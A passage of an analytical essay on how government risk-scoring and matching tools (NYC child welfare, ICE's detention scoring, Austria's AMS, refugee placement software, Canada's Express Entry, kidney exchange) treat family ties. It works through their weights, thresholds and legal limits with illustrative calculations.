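New York City's Administration for Children's Services chose a different target. It built a model that predicts whether a child will suffer severe harm and began using it in 2018. The Social Science Research Council's Just Tech traces the city's work on these models to the deaths of two children. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) revealed how the model works, using an internal audit that the agency released after a public records request.

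The model uses 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The variables include the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, a caretaker's physical and mental health, and the length in minutes of calls about the child. The score determines which cases get an extra review. The agency opens tens of thousands of investigations a year and can give this review to 200 or 300 cases a month. A senior specialist may then tell the investigators to interview relatives or consult the agency's lawyers.

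The model predicts severe harm rather than removal. Severe harm is closer to what a child protection agency wants to prevent, but it is rare, and according to the agency's audit, the model's predictions are more likely to be wrong than right.

That alone doesn't make the tool bad. Suppose, for illustration, that in one flagged family in 40 a child would be severely harmed without a review, that this harm counts as 10,000 on the scale used earlier, and that a review prevents it one time in ten. The average benefit of a review is then 10,000 × 1/40 × 1/10, or 25. If a review costs the agency 20, it is worth doing, even though 39 flags in 40 are mistaken. But if the fear and intrusion also harm the family by 25, the total is 45, which exceeds the benefit. Whether the tool does more good than harm therefore depends on how much harm the reviews prevent and how much they do to families, and the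 agency has published neither figure.

Karlena Hamblin's experience shows some of the second quantity. She told The Markup that she was "always worried". She grew up in foster care, and her son entered it after she sought psychiatric help. When Hamblin was three months pregnant with her daughter, the agency began discussing the child's future. Hamblin will probably never learn whether the model flagged her, because the agency doesn't tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers.

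### Does screening only start an inquiry?

Both agencies have a defence against much of this. A screening score does not itself remove a child from a family. Allegheny County Department of Human Services points out that once a screener has decided on an investigation, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. According to Defector, the New York agency argues that its algorithms need no public oversight because they only order cases for staff review. Caseworkers also use their own judgement, and Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that they seldom changed a decision to match a score.

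The defence is right that good screening can keep investigators away from families who don't need them. Before Allegheny County had the tool, screeners sent investigators to 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, and only one percent of those investigations led to a removal within two years. Many parents must have gone through a frightening visit for nothing. After the county adopted the tool, investigations of the lowest-risk families fell.

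Investigations of the highest-risk families rose, and investigators can remove children only from homes that screeners send them to. Suppose one investigation in ten ends in a removal. If screeners send investigators to 40 percent of a group of families, 4 percent of the group lose a child. If seeing the score leads screeners to send investigators to 80 percent, and the additional families are like the rest, 8 percent lose a child. This increase would occur even if the investigators never saw the score.

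*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which gives a more direct test. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County and randomised whether supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. The supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, much as the reviewers in New York do. Although the score was meant only to direct their attention, access to it led to more family separations, by increasing foster-care placements among the children at highest predicted risk. Those children also received more services, while little changed for lower-risk children.

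Some of those separations may well have protected children, since later reports of maltreatment fell. Reports may also have fallen because children in foster care no longer lived in the homes that people were reporting. The trial's results don't apply directly to Allegheny, where the score isn't available after the first decision, but they do undermine the general claim that a score can't affect removals as long as a person makes the final decision.

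A malicious call can also make a family look more dangerous the next time somebody reports them. Jasmine Mitchell, a film student in New York, went through two investigations in about a year. The agency found no basis for either, and she blames the first on a former boyfriend and the second on a business partner with a grudge. In New York, earlier calls about a child raise a family's score. In Allegheny, past reports count whether or not anyone confirmed them, until the county deletes them from its records.

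Marisa Kaufman, a spokesperson for New York's child welfare agency, told The Markup that the agency hadn't studied how its extra reviews affect the outcome of a case, including removal, and that designing such an experiment wasn't feasible. The Colorado and Northampton trials ran experiments by randomising who could see the score, while staff still decided every case. Even without a trial, the agency could estimate the effect of its reviews by comparing families just above the cut-off for a review with families just below it, who have almost the same score but don't get one.

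## Family and community ties as points in a risk score

Family ties can help predict what a person will do, so a system may use information about them even if it gives no weight to the harm it does to families. In an early example, the Vera Foundation, now the Vera Institute of Justice, began interviewing defendants in Manhattan in 1961 who would otherwise have waited in jail for trial because they couldn't pay bail. If its staff thought a defendant would come back to court, they recommended release on only a promise to return.

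Vera's staff scored defendants on a point scale. Living with family and keeping in touch with other relatives earned three points, and doing only one of these earned two. A year at the same address was worth three points and a steady job up to three more, while past convictions lowered the total. Anyone with five points and an address in the New York area qualified for a recommendation, so a person with no savings and no job could get one on family and residence alone.

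In an early experiment, Vera withheld its recommendations for a randomly chosen control group. Judges released about 60 percent of the defendants Vera recommended, but only about 15 percent of the equally suitable defendants in the control group. Over three years, fewer than two percent of the roughly 3,500 people released on Vera's advice failed to return to court. This doesn't prove that family ties brought them back. To test that, Vera would have had to release people with low scores too and compare the return rates.

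Many later tools dropped these questions. The Public Safety Assessment, which the Arnold Foundation introduced in 2013 and courts in many American states adopted, uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charges, convictions, jail sentences and missed court dates. Its developers reported that interview answers didn't improve the forecast once they had the court records. Leaving the questions out also helps in practice, because nobody has to check whether a defendant lives with his sister, and a homeless defendant doesn't lose points for having no address. A father no longer gets credit for his children, but his score is no less accurate if the records forecast his attendance equally well. Vera's points never measured what jail would do to his children, so a court that cares about this has to ask about it separately, whichever tool it uses.

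### When caring for a child lowers a score

Family ties helped defendants on Vera's scale, but in a model built by Austria's public employment service, the AMS, looking after a child counted against women. The model estimated a job-seeker's chance of finding enough work within a set period, using weights computed from past cases. In the formula that its developers published as an example, being a woman subtracted 0.14 from the score, and having care duties subtracted another 0.15 for women only.

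The model converts the score s into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A woman whose other details add nothing to the formula's starting value of 0.10 scores −0.04 if she has no care duties, which gives her an estimated 49 percent chance of finding work. With care duties, her score falls to −0.19 and her estimated chance to 45 percent. The formula deducts no points for care duties from the father of the same child.

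This may well have been an accurate forecast, since mothers did find work less often, partly because of how employers treated them and how little childcare they could get. The minus sign reflects that history, but it doesn't show whether a mother should get more help or less. The AMS planned to sort people into groups with good, middling and poor prospects, and to spend most of its training money on the middle group. A lower score could therefore help a mother by moving her from the top group to the middle one, or deprive her of a training course by moving her from the middle group to the bottom one. Austria's data protection authority stopped the planned nationwide introduction in 2020, and the dispute went to the courts.

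### What a family was worth in the detention tool

The Risk Classification Assessment, which ICE runs on the people it arrests, is closer to Vera's scale, since officials chose the points by hand. A lower total means a lower flight risk. Evans and Koulish found 19 versions of the tool in the records they obtained, but the large changes came in January 2014 and February 2015. These are the points for the main community ties:

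| Fact about the person | First version | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with immediate family | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Six months or more at the same address | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| US citizen husband, wife or child | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Property or considerable assets in the community | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Military service, their own or a spouse's | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Pending application for an immigration benefit | −2 | −2 | Removed |
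| Permission to work | −1 | −1 | Removed |
| A lawyer | −1 | −1 | Removed |

The first two versions also added two points for having no stable address and two for having no established family or community support. Other points came from a person's record, such as five for three or more earlier voluntary returns to the home country and five for a final deportation order that the person wasn't appealing.

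The tool then sorted the totals into levels, and ICE moved the boundaries each time it changed the points:

| Flight risk | First version | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −5 or less | −2 or less | 1 or less |
| Medium | −4 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 8 |
| High | 2 or more | 3 or more | 9 or more |

Finally, the tool combined the flight level with the danger level. The recommendations below apply to people whom the law doesn't require ICE to detain, and who have no "special vulnerability" on record:

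| Danger | Flight risk | First version | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Detain, bond possible | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond |
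| Medium | High | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain without bond |
| High | Low | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain without bond |
| High | Medium | Detain, bond possible | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |
| High | High | Detain, bond possible | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

Family ties also affected how much bond the tool suggested. When it recommended detention with bond, it added the danger and flight scores and multiplied the sum by $1,000. Someone with a danger score of 12 and a flight score of −4 would get a suggested bond of $8,000. In the first version, having a citizen child lowered the suggested bond by $2,000.

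A risk score that counts family ties in a person's favor puts people without family at a disadvantage. For example, a young asylum seeker whose parents threw him out for being gay might have been in the country for a month and be sleeping on acquaintances' sofas. Having no stable address and no support gives him four points. Under the first version of the tool, those points would have made him a high flight risk, and the tool would have recommended detention with bond even if he had never committed a crime. He may be harder to find than a father with a house, but he would be in jail partly because he has nobody, and he is less likely than the father to know someone who could pay his bond.

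### One father under three sets of rules

Suppose ICE arrests a man with no criminal record. He has lived for two years at the same address with his noncitizen wife and their US citizen son. Nothing else in his file adds or subtracts points.

Under the first version, he gets one point off for living with his family, one for his address and two for his son. His total of −4 makes him a medium flight risk, and the tool leaves the decision to a supervisor. With one more point off, the tool would have recommended releasing him. He could have got that point by having a lawyer or a valid government identity document, though neither affects how much his son needs him.

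In the 2014 version, the same three facts are worth three points each, so his total falls to −9. This is far below the new boundary for low risk, and the tool recommends release. From February 2015, they are worth one point each, so his total is −3, but the boundary has also moved and the tool still recommends release.

This assumes he came to the country before 2014. The 2015 version added 14 points for anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014. If he had, his total would be 11, a high flight risk, and a supervisor would decide. The new points followed the Obama administration's November 2014 enforcement priorities, which put recent arrivals near the top of the list for deportation.

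The 2015 form still included questions about family, but the answers could rarely change the recommendation. According to Evans and Koulish, community ties could take off at most six points. For a recent unauthorised entrant, that reduced the score from 14 to 8, which changed the risk from high to medium, but the 2015 recommendations were the same for both at every level of danger. A person who had come earlier and had no deportation order started at zero, which already counted as low risk, with or without a family. Ties did matter for a few people in between, such as someone with an unknown date of entry and an old deportation order that ICE had never carried out. That person started at two points, and a single tie moved them from medium to low risk.

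### Scores that followed the supervisors

The points changed in 2014 because supervisors kept disagreeing with the tool. As of February 2013, just after ICE had introduced it nationwide, they overrode 25 percent of its recommendations. The largest group of overrides involved people in expedited removal, a fast procedure in which an officer can order deportation without a hearing. The tool had recommended bond for them, and supervisors refused it. The next largest group involved drunk driving. In about 30 percent of cases with a drunk driving charge or conviction, supervisors rejected the tool's recommendation of bond and detained the person without bond. Some field offices detained everyone arrested for drunk driving, while others set a standard bond of $25,000.

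Overall, supervisors were harsher than the tool. They detained 76 percent of people without bond, while the tool recommended this for 47 percent. But they also released 10 percent, while the tool recommended release for 0.8 percent. Most of the people they released must have been people the tool had recommended for bond or people from the fifth of cases in which it had made no recommendation.

In January 2014, ICE's headquarters told field offices that new scores would bring the tool closer to the agency's priorities and to supervisors' actual decisions. It expected fewer overrides as a result. The new scores made the tool harsher towards people with criminal records and more lenient towards people with community ties and no record. This change raised the points for the father's son from two to three.

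The same adjustment could also cancel the benefit. ICE lowered the maximum score for low danger from four points to three, and two recent traffic offences were worth four. If the father had twice driven without a licence, which many states won't issue to undocumented residents, he was now rated a medium danger. The tool then sent his case to a supervisor, despite his flight score of −9. A year later ICE stopped counting most traffic offences.

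Learning from supervisors has some merit, since they handle these cases every day and the tool may have been wrong in some of the quarter of cases where they overrode it. But ICE had introduced the tool partly to check their habits. Evans and Koulish found no sign in the released records that the agency had examined whether people with low scores later missed hearings or committed crimes, so the points assigned for having a child are hard to defend as a forecast. Those points went from two to three and then to one between 2013 and 2015, and nobody produced evidence that the effect of children on whether parents stayed in town had changed in the same way.

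### The flag for people who care for others

The tool also took account of family through a "special vulnerability" flag, which officers had to consider before the tool calculated any score. The flag covered caretakers and people who were seriously ill or pregnant, among others. For caretakers, the officer was supposed to note the dependant's age, any infirmity and who was looking after them now. A reference guide also told officers to ask whether anyone depended on the person financially, and whether the person feared for their children's safety in someone else's care.

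These are good questions about what detention would do to a family, but the tool reduced the answers to a yes-or-no flag. A mother whose teenager was staying with a trusted aunt got the same flag as a mother whose three small children had nobody to care for them. In its first two years, the tool recommended release for flagged people with low scores for both danger and flight risk. All other flagged people went to a supervisor if the law didn't require their detention and they hadn't come back after an earlier deportation.

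The flag therefore had a limited effect. Under the first version, it turned every recommendation to detain with bond into a decision for a supervisor. It did nothing for a caretaker with low danger and medium flight risk, since a supervisor already decided those cases. In 2014 it may have hurt her, because the tool had begun to recommend release at those levels. If the rule for flagged people stayed the same, her flag would have sent her case to a supervisor instead.

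A supervisor could detain a flagged person without overriding anything, and so didn't have to explain why. According to the training materials, supervisors should weigh the person's crimes and risk factors, the severity of the vulnerability and the detention facility's capacity to deal with it. The last factor makes sense for a man with diabetes, who may do well enough in a facility with a good clinic, but a facility can't replace a detained parent's care for a child at home. The only worked example of a vulnerability in the training materials was a man with diabetes. The officer in the example recommended his release, but under the guide, similar cases could end differently.

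Early figures from ICE suggest that the flag helped some people. By February 2013, about six months after ICE began piloting the tool, officers had flagged 6.3 percent of the people they processed. ICE released 27 percent of those flagged, compared with 10 percent of everybody processed. These figures don't isolate the flag's effect, because ICE might have released some of them anyway, such as pregnant women or frail old men. Among flagged people whom the law didn't require ICE to detain, the agency still held 63 percent. That figure covers every type of vulnerability, so the share for caretakers alone may have been different.

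New York's later record was worse. Koulish and Evans report that by 2019, ICE's office there held about 85 percent of flagged people without bond, including some whose detention was mandatory.

Timing also caused problems. A mother may not tell the officer who arrests her that she has a child at home, for fear that the government will take the child too, but she might tell a nurse a week later. The released records contain no procedure for detention staff to report this to the officers who ran the tool, or for those officers to rerun it with this information, although they did rerun it when a detainee broke the facility's rules.

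### What the tool didn't ask

Officials admitted that the tool ignored length of lawful status, arrival as a minor and a lack of ties to the home country. According to their training materials, it also ignored national security threats, eligibility for relief from deportation or for the visas available to victims of crime and trafficking, conditions in the home country, and a nationality that made deportation unlikely.

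Some of these omissions are odd even for a tool that only predicts whether someone will flee. A woman who is likely to win her case has a strong reason to come to court, and if her home country refuses to take people back, detaining her to deport her may achieve nothing. Other omissions matter mainly for fairness. The tool treated a man who arrived at age two and remembers no other country the same as one who arrived at thirty, though their positions are different.

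Supervisors were supposed to make up for this. The review screen showed the person's name, age, nationality and case status, the levels of danger and flight risk, and whether there was a vulnerability. Supervisors could look up the facts behind the levels, but didn't have to. They had to click a link marked "info" to see the wider list of considerations that the Obama administration wanted them to weigh, which included close relatives with legal status. The tool didn't prompt them to record whether any of these had affected the decision.

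### Why the law asks about flight and danger

Immigration detention is civil, meaning it isn't punishment for a crime. The US Supreme Court has held that the government may use civil detention only in narrow, nonpunitive circumstances. In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), the Court discussed two purposes for detaining immigrants: preventing danger to the community and making sure people appear for their proceedings. The tool's two scores match these purposes.

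The limit protects families, among others, because it bars the government from jailing a father to deter other families from coming. In a constitutional argument they describe as preliminary, Evans and Koulish say the 2015 version broke this limit because the government used it to detain people for being enforcement priorities while labeling them flight risks. They cite analyses of government data which found that most immigrants in deportation proceedings attend all their hearings, and that the vast majority of newly arrived asylum seekers attend their first ones. Date of entry may still help predict who will disappear, since recent arrivals have had less time to put down roots, but 14 points is a lot for a factor that nobody had tested.

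Under the same limit, harm to a family doesn't count separately. A father's children can be evidence that he will come to court. If he is likely to come and isn't dangerous, he should go home whether or not he has children. If he is likely to run, his children's distress doesn't make him less likely to. In the terms of the threshold formula, the legal test includes the risk of a missed hearing and the harm it would cause, but not the harm detention does to the family.

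Section 236(a) of the Immigration and Nationality Act gives officials some discretion over people whose detention isn't mandatory. ICE can hold them, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them on conditions without a bond. In a close case, an officer could choose release because a child needs her father. But the tool's scoring gives the officer no prompt to do so, and the caretaker flag only leaves the question for officials to decide.

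### The version that couldn't recommend release

ICE removed the recommendation of bond in 2015 and the recommendation to release in June 2017, under the first Trump administration. The father with a son and a steady address would still have scored as a low risk, but no score now led to his release. According to Koulish and Evans, the only substantive recommendation left was detention without bond. The New York Civil Liberties Union says that the program recommended detention for everyone and that an officer had to override it to release anybody.

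As in 2014, the software changed after officers had already changed how they made decisions. Koulish and Evans studied 33,413 cases from ICE's New York office and found that officers there began rejecting recommendations of release in February 2017, four months before the change to the tool.

In 2020 the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defender group, sued over what they called ICE's no-release policy in New York (*Velesaca v. Decker*). The Intercept reported their finding that the share of low-risk people detained without bond rose from 53 percent between 2013 and June 2017 to 97 percent between then and September 2019. The article describes these figures as the tool's recommendations, but they look more like ICE's final decisions, since earlier versions of the tool recommended release for anyone with low scores for both danger and flight. The groups also pointed out that ICE was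 arresting more people without criminal convictions over this period, so the share released should have risen if officers had really assessed each person.

Later that year, a federal judge in Manhattan issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. It required the New York office to stop applying a blanket policy and decide each person's detention individually. This was an important win for people like the father, though under the regulations each decision is still about flight and danger. The order could lead an officer to take his stable home seriously as evidence, but it didn't require anyone to consider how his son would manage.

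### A forecast for people outside detention

ICE also uses a predictive model for people it has released into its Alternatives to Detention programmes, which monitor them while their cases continue. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory of AI systems lists the model as the "Hurricane Score". It estimates how likely a person is to "fail to comply" with check-in requirements, and officers may consider the score in decisions about that person.

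The effect of family ties on a risk score depends partly on what the model is trained to predict. A mother who misses a check-in because her baby is in hospital has failed to comply, and so has a man who has moved to another state and thrown away his phone. If the training data records both as failures, the model learns to predict a mixture of flight and ordinary family trouble. Being a parent could then raise the predicted risk, as with care duties in Austria. Whether this hurts parents would depend on what officers do with a high score. They could ring the mother to rearrange the appointment, or monitor her more closely or detain her.

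### Detention with no assessment at all

Using a risk score, even a badly designed one, assumes that ICE might release some of the people it arrests. The second Trump administration has tried to rule out release for a large group of them. In 2025 it took the position that a 1996 law requires detention for anyone who entered the country illegally, however long ago, with no right to a bond hearing. Earlier administrations, including Trump's first, generally let such people ask an immigration judge for release if they had settled in the country.

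The points for family make no difference for a person in mandatory detention. The tool's original rules recommended detention without bond for people facing certain deportation charges, whatever their flight score and even if they were flagged as caretakers. The new policy applies the same treatment to people who may have no criminal record and have lived in the country for decades.

Detainees have challenged the mandatory detention policy through habeas corpus petitions, in which they ask a federal court to rule their detention unlawful. Vladeck reports more than 97,000 immigration petitions since January 2025 and says they have succeeded at a remarkable rate (*266. The Attorney General Jumps the Shark (Again)*). More than 500 federal judges ruled against the policy in some 20,000 cases over about a year (Villagran, *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, 2026). Nine of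 the eleven federal appeals courts that considered the question also rejected the policy. The two exceptions were the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, and the Eighth, which covers Minnesota (Associated Press, *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration’s mandatory detention policy for immigrants*, 2026).

A detainee's chances have therefore depended partly on geography. The Rio Times' *US Judge Orders Cuban Migrant Freed* (2026) describes the case of Carlos Casanueva Ferro, a Cuban asylum seeker whom ICE detained in Nashville on 26 October 2026. The appeals court for Tennessee had ruled against the policy in May, and the government conceded that the ruling decided his case. On 5 November a judge ordered his release because he hadn't had a bond hearing. In Texas, the same policy could have kept him in detention. The government argues that the conflicting rulings have produced an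 unworkable patchwork.

FOX 9's *Can ICE hold detainees indefinitely?* reports that after the Eighth Circuit sided with the government, most detainees in Minnesota who went to court still won their release or a bond hearing. They won on other grounds, arguing that ICE had arrested them unconstitutionally or broken its own procedures. These arguments help people who can find a lawyer to make them, and don't depend on whether the person has children.

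On 1 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to settle the question in *Rhoney v. Barbosa da Cunha*. The justices should hear arguments early in 2027 and rule by the end of June, according to The Korea Times' *US Supreme Court to review indefinite immigrant detention* (2026). ICE was holding 66,000 people in July 2026, though the policy doesn't apply to all of them. Law360's *Justices To Review Bond For Detained Noncitizens* reports that the Court will decide in a separate case whether immigrants facing deportation over criminal convictions or alleged links to terrorism can get a bond hearing once their detention becomes unreasonably long.

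Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian, had lived in the United States for about two decades when agents detained him after a traffic stop in Massachusetts. The BL:UF's *The Supreme Court Will Hear the Case That Could Let ICE Detain* (2026) reports that he is married, has two children and ran a small construction business. A federal judge ordered his release, and an appeals court agreed. If the Supreme Court also agrees, people in his position will again be able to ask an immigration judge for bond. The judge will consider whether they are dangerous and whether they will return to court, and having two children at home will count as a reason to think they will return.

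## Giving human factors a weight, a limit or a priority

A system can also count family ties for their own sake, even if they predict nothing. Its designers can give a tie a weight in a sum, make it a constraint that every decision must meet, or use it as a priority only when options are otherwise about equal.

### One family, two towns

Suppose a government is choosing where to settle a refugee family. In town A the mother has a 60% chance of finding work, but the family knows nobody there. In town B her chance is 48%, and her sister lives nearby.

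With weights, each town gets a total value from the same kind of sum as ICE's risk score, except that each weight now reflects how much something matters to the family, not how well it forecasts flight or danger. Let the chance of work have a weight of 1, and let k be the weight on having a close relative nearby:

V = chance of work + k × r

Here r is 1 if a close relative lives nearby and 0 if not. Town A scores 0.60 and town B scores 0.48 + k, so B ranks higher if k is more than 0.12.

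A weight is the amount of one goal that may be given up for another. Setting k at 0.15 means accepting a drop of up to 15 percentage points in the mother's chance of work to put her near her sister. An official who says only that family is "very important" hasn't given a weight, because the official hasn't said how large a drop to accept.

If having a relative nearby is a constraint, officials consider only towns where the family has one. They then choose Town B regardless of the chance of work there.

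If relatives count only as a tie-breaker, officials choose the town with the better chance of work and consider where relatives live only when the chances are equal. Exact ties are rare when a model calculates chances to several decimal places, so a strict tie-breaker would hardly ever help anyone. Designers can avoid this by treating chances within, say, 0.05 of each other as equal.

| Chance of work in A | Chance of work in B | Weight of 0.15 on a relative nearby | Relative nearby as a constraint | Relative decides if chances are within 0.05 |
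|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.48 | B | B | A |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | B | B | B |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | A | B | A |

If officials compare towns two at a time, a margin of 0.05 can leave them without a winner. For example, town C might have a 0.56 chance of work and a cousin, and town D a 0.52 chance and a second sister. C beats A because their chances are within 0.05 and a cousin is better than nobody. D beats C because a sister is closer than a cousin. But A beats D because its chance of work is 0.08 higher, which is more than the margin. Officials can avoid this by first listing every town within 0.05 of the best chance of work, which leaves A and C, and then choosing the one with the closest relative.

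A constraint makes sense where hardly any gain could justify the loss, such as separating a small child from her mother by sending them to different towns. It is a blunt way to handle losses that come in degrees, such as living two hours from an aunt instead of one. Constraints can also be impossible to meet. If town B has no housing left, somebody has to decide whether the family waits, goes to town A, or takes a place meant for another family.

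### How refugee placement tools handle relatives

HIAS, an American resettlement agency, has used software called Annie since 2017 to help choose communities for refugees. Ahani, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*, set out what it maximises:

total expected employment = Σ uᵢₗ xᵢₗ

Here uᵢₗ is the model's prediction of how many people in family i will find work in community l, and xᵢₗ is 1 if the family goes there and 0 otherwise. The government assessed resettlement agencies on how many refugees had work within 90 days of arrival, which helps explain the choice of objective.

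Annie handles family mostly through constraints. Relatives who travel together count as one case, which the software can't split. The model can also rule out placing a single parent in a community without support for single parents by setting that match's employment score to minus infinity, so no gain elsewhere can outweigh it. The agency automatically settles refugees near any relatives or other connections they already have in the United States, so the software optimises placements only for the rest, known as "free cases".

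The objective can still put large families at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to. Children count toward the limit on how many people each community takes, but the objective counts only people who find work. Suppose the best community has six places left and would raise each adult's chance of work by 0.10. Giving the places to six single adults would add 0.6 expected jobs, while giving them to a couple with four young children would add 0.2. Other things being equal, the software would send the couple and their children elsewhere.

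*Human-Centric Decision Support Tools*, a 2021 paper on Annie's design, describes a screen that shows staff each family's language, nationality and composition, including whether it is a large or single-parent family. Staff can use the screen to change the recommended matches.

Switzerland has tested a similar tool, GeoMatch, in a randomised trial. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,000 refugee cases that the government placed between January 2020 and June 2023. Half got a recommendation for the canton, or region, where the tool's models predicted the best fit for employment. The other half got a random recommendation from the available places. The two groups had separate but identical sets of places, so the tool couldn't succeed just by sending more people to richer cantons. Neither the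 refugees nor the placement officers knew which kind of recommendation each case had received.

Over three years, the tool raised the average share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points, from 22.3 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so the true gain could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. By the end of the third year, the share of cases with at least one adult in work was 5.2 points higher than the control group's 47.7 percent. Nearly all the benefit went to people placed in 2022 and 2023. The researchers, who also built the tool, think the pandemic made its earlier forecasts unreliable, but they hadn't specified in advance that they would compare results by year of placement.

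This is good evidence that matching can help refugees find work, but we can learn little from it about families. The average case contained 1.34 people, and only 16 percent of the adults were women. The government placed people separately from the trial if they had close family ties in a particular canton or certain medical needs. The remaining, or "free", cases made up only about a third of placements in the relevant asylum procedure. Officers rejected about 3 percent of the recommendations they saw, and according to their notes, many of the rejected cases also involved family or medical needs.

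The Swiss system treats some ties as constraints and gives the others no weight. A refugee with a cousin or an old neighbour in Geneva may be a free case, and GeoMatch would then give Geneva no extra weight, even if the refugee's employment prospects there were only slightly worse than in another canton. A small weight for such ties, or a tie-breaker, could help this refugee while barely reducing employment.

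Some of the constraints work against community ties. Swiss rules spread certain nationalities across the cantons in fixed proportions, so the tool can't, for example, place more Afghans where there is already a large Afghan community. Few people in the trial later moved to another canton, but the law restricts such moves, so this doesn't show that they were happy where they were.

### What a sibling is worth in Canada

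Canada gives family ties an explicit weight in Express Entry, the system that ranks skilled workers who want to immigrate. The government invites the highest-ranked candidates to apply for permanent residence. Under the immigration department's *Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) criteria*, a candidate gets 15 points for an adult brother or sister who lives in Canada and is a citizen or permanent resident.

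For a candidate without a partner, the 15 points for a sibling equal the difference in points between a bachelor's and a master's degree, and are about what the candidate loses by getting three years older in their early thirties. A provincial nomination is worth 600 points, forty times as much as a sibling. A sibling counts the same wherever in Canada they live.

The government introduced the sibling points in June 2017 because, according to its announcement, CNW's *Express Entry to begin awarding additional points* (2017), newcomers with siblings in Canada integrate better. This reason treats having a sibling there as a predictor of integration. IRCC's *Consultations on Reforms to Express Entry’s Federal High Skilled Programs* later proposed removing or changing the points because having a sibling in Canada is a relatively weak predictor of how well a candidate does economically. This finding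 would be no reason to remove the points if they were there because siblings should be able to live in the same country. The points remained after the changes that took effect on 3 November 2026.

The points rules for partners can give candidates a reason to leave their partner behind. A candidate who brings a partner can earn fewer points for their own age, education and language, though the partner's qualifications can make up the difference. A 29-year-old with a bachelor's degree, a language score at level 9 in all four skills and no work experience in Canada gets 354 points for age, education and first language if travelling alone. With a partner who has finished secondary school but has no language test or Canadian work experience, the total is 330. The points for having a sister in Canada would not cover the 24-point difference.

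The candidate gets the higher score if the partner stays behind. IRCC acknowledges that the partner rules have lowered some candidates' scores and may have influenced whether families immigrated together. The points were meant to reflect how a partner affects the main applicant's economic prospects, and they don't account for the separation they may encourage.

### Where the weights come from

Officials can ask experts to rank the factors and then convert the ranking into weights. One standard formula gives three ranked factors weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The experts choose only the order, so the sizes of the weights come from the formula. A ranking also leaves out how much of each factor is at stake. An expert might well rank work above relatives, yet think that having a sister nearby matters more than raising the chance of finding work from 48% to 60%.

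Another method is to infer the weight from past decisions. If placement officers chose the town with a relative about half the time when doing so lowered the chance of finding work by 15 percentage points, their implied weight for a relative is about 0.15. This method at least uses choices that had consequences, but it also copies the officers' mistakes, much as ICE did when it adjusted its points to match its supervisors' decisions. If officers never knew about the relatives, the method will give relatives a weight of zero.

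Researchers can also ask the public to choose between pairs of cases. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors. They first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient should affect who gets a kidney. In eighteen answers, people said that having dependants, such as children, should count, and in five they said it shouldn't. Dependants came fourth, well behind age, health-related behaviour and general health, and the researchers kept only the top three.

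The question was open-ended, so the ranking partly reflects what came to mind. The instructions also gave age as an example, and age ranked first. More people might have chosen dependants if the researchers had asked about them directly. A human factor can therefore be left out before anyone calculates its weight.

Next, 289 people compared eight imaginary patients in every possible pair. The researchers turned their choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer patient i to patient j is

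P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

If 75 percent of people choose one patient over another, the first patient's score is three times the second's. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness got a score of 1, while a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer got 0.003.

The researchers used these scores only as a priority. Their program first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the scores to choose between solutions that achieved it. They had never asked whether one favoured patient should outweigh two others, so they didn't use the scores to decide that.

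In simulations, the program matched the top-scoring type of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type, while the overall share of patients matched stayed at about 62 percent. Most of the change was among patients whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made almost no difference.

That is encouraging for anyone worried about setting exact weights, but it applies to weights used to break ties. When a weight is part of a sum, its exact value can matter a lot. For example, the refugee family goes to town A if k is 0.11 and to town B if k is 0.13. Freedman and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of the method and advise against using their weights in a real exchange, partly because online survey workers may not represent the public, let alone patients and doctors.

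People also change their answers when a choice is repeated. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports two small experiments that repeated choices about who should get a kidney over as many as ten sessions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study, in which 404 people completed at least three sessions. Each choice described two patients by eight facts, including how many children depended on them. When people saw the same pair again, their answers differed from their usual choice about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

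If those changes are random, averaging over many people will remove much of the problem. But Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. The choices alone don't show whether these participants had worked out what they cared about, in which case an agency would want to use their later answers, or were tired, in which case it would want the earlier ones.

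### A model tested on invented people

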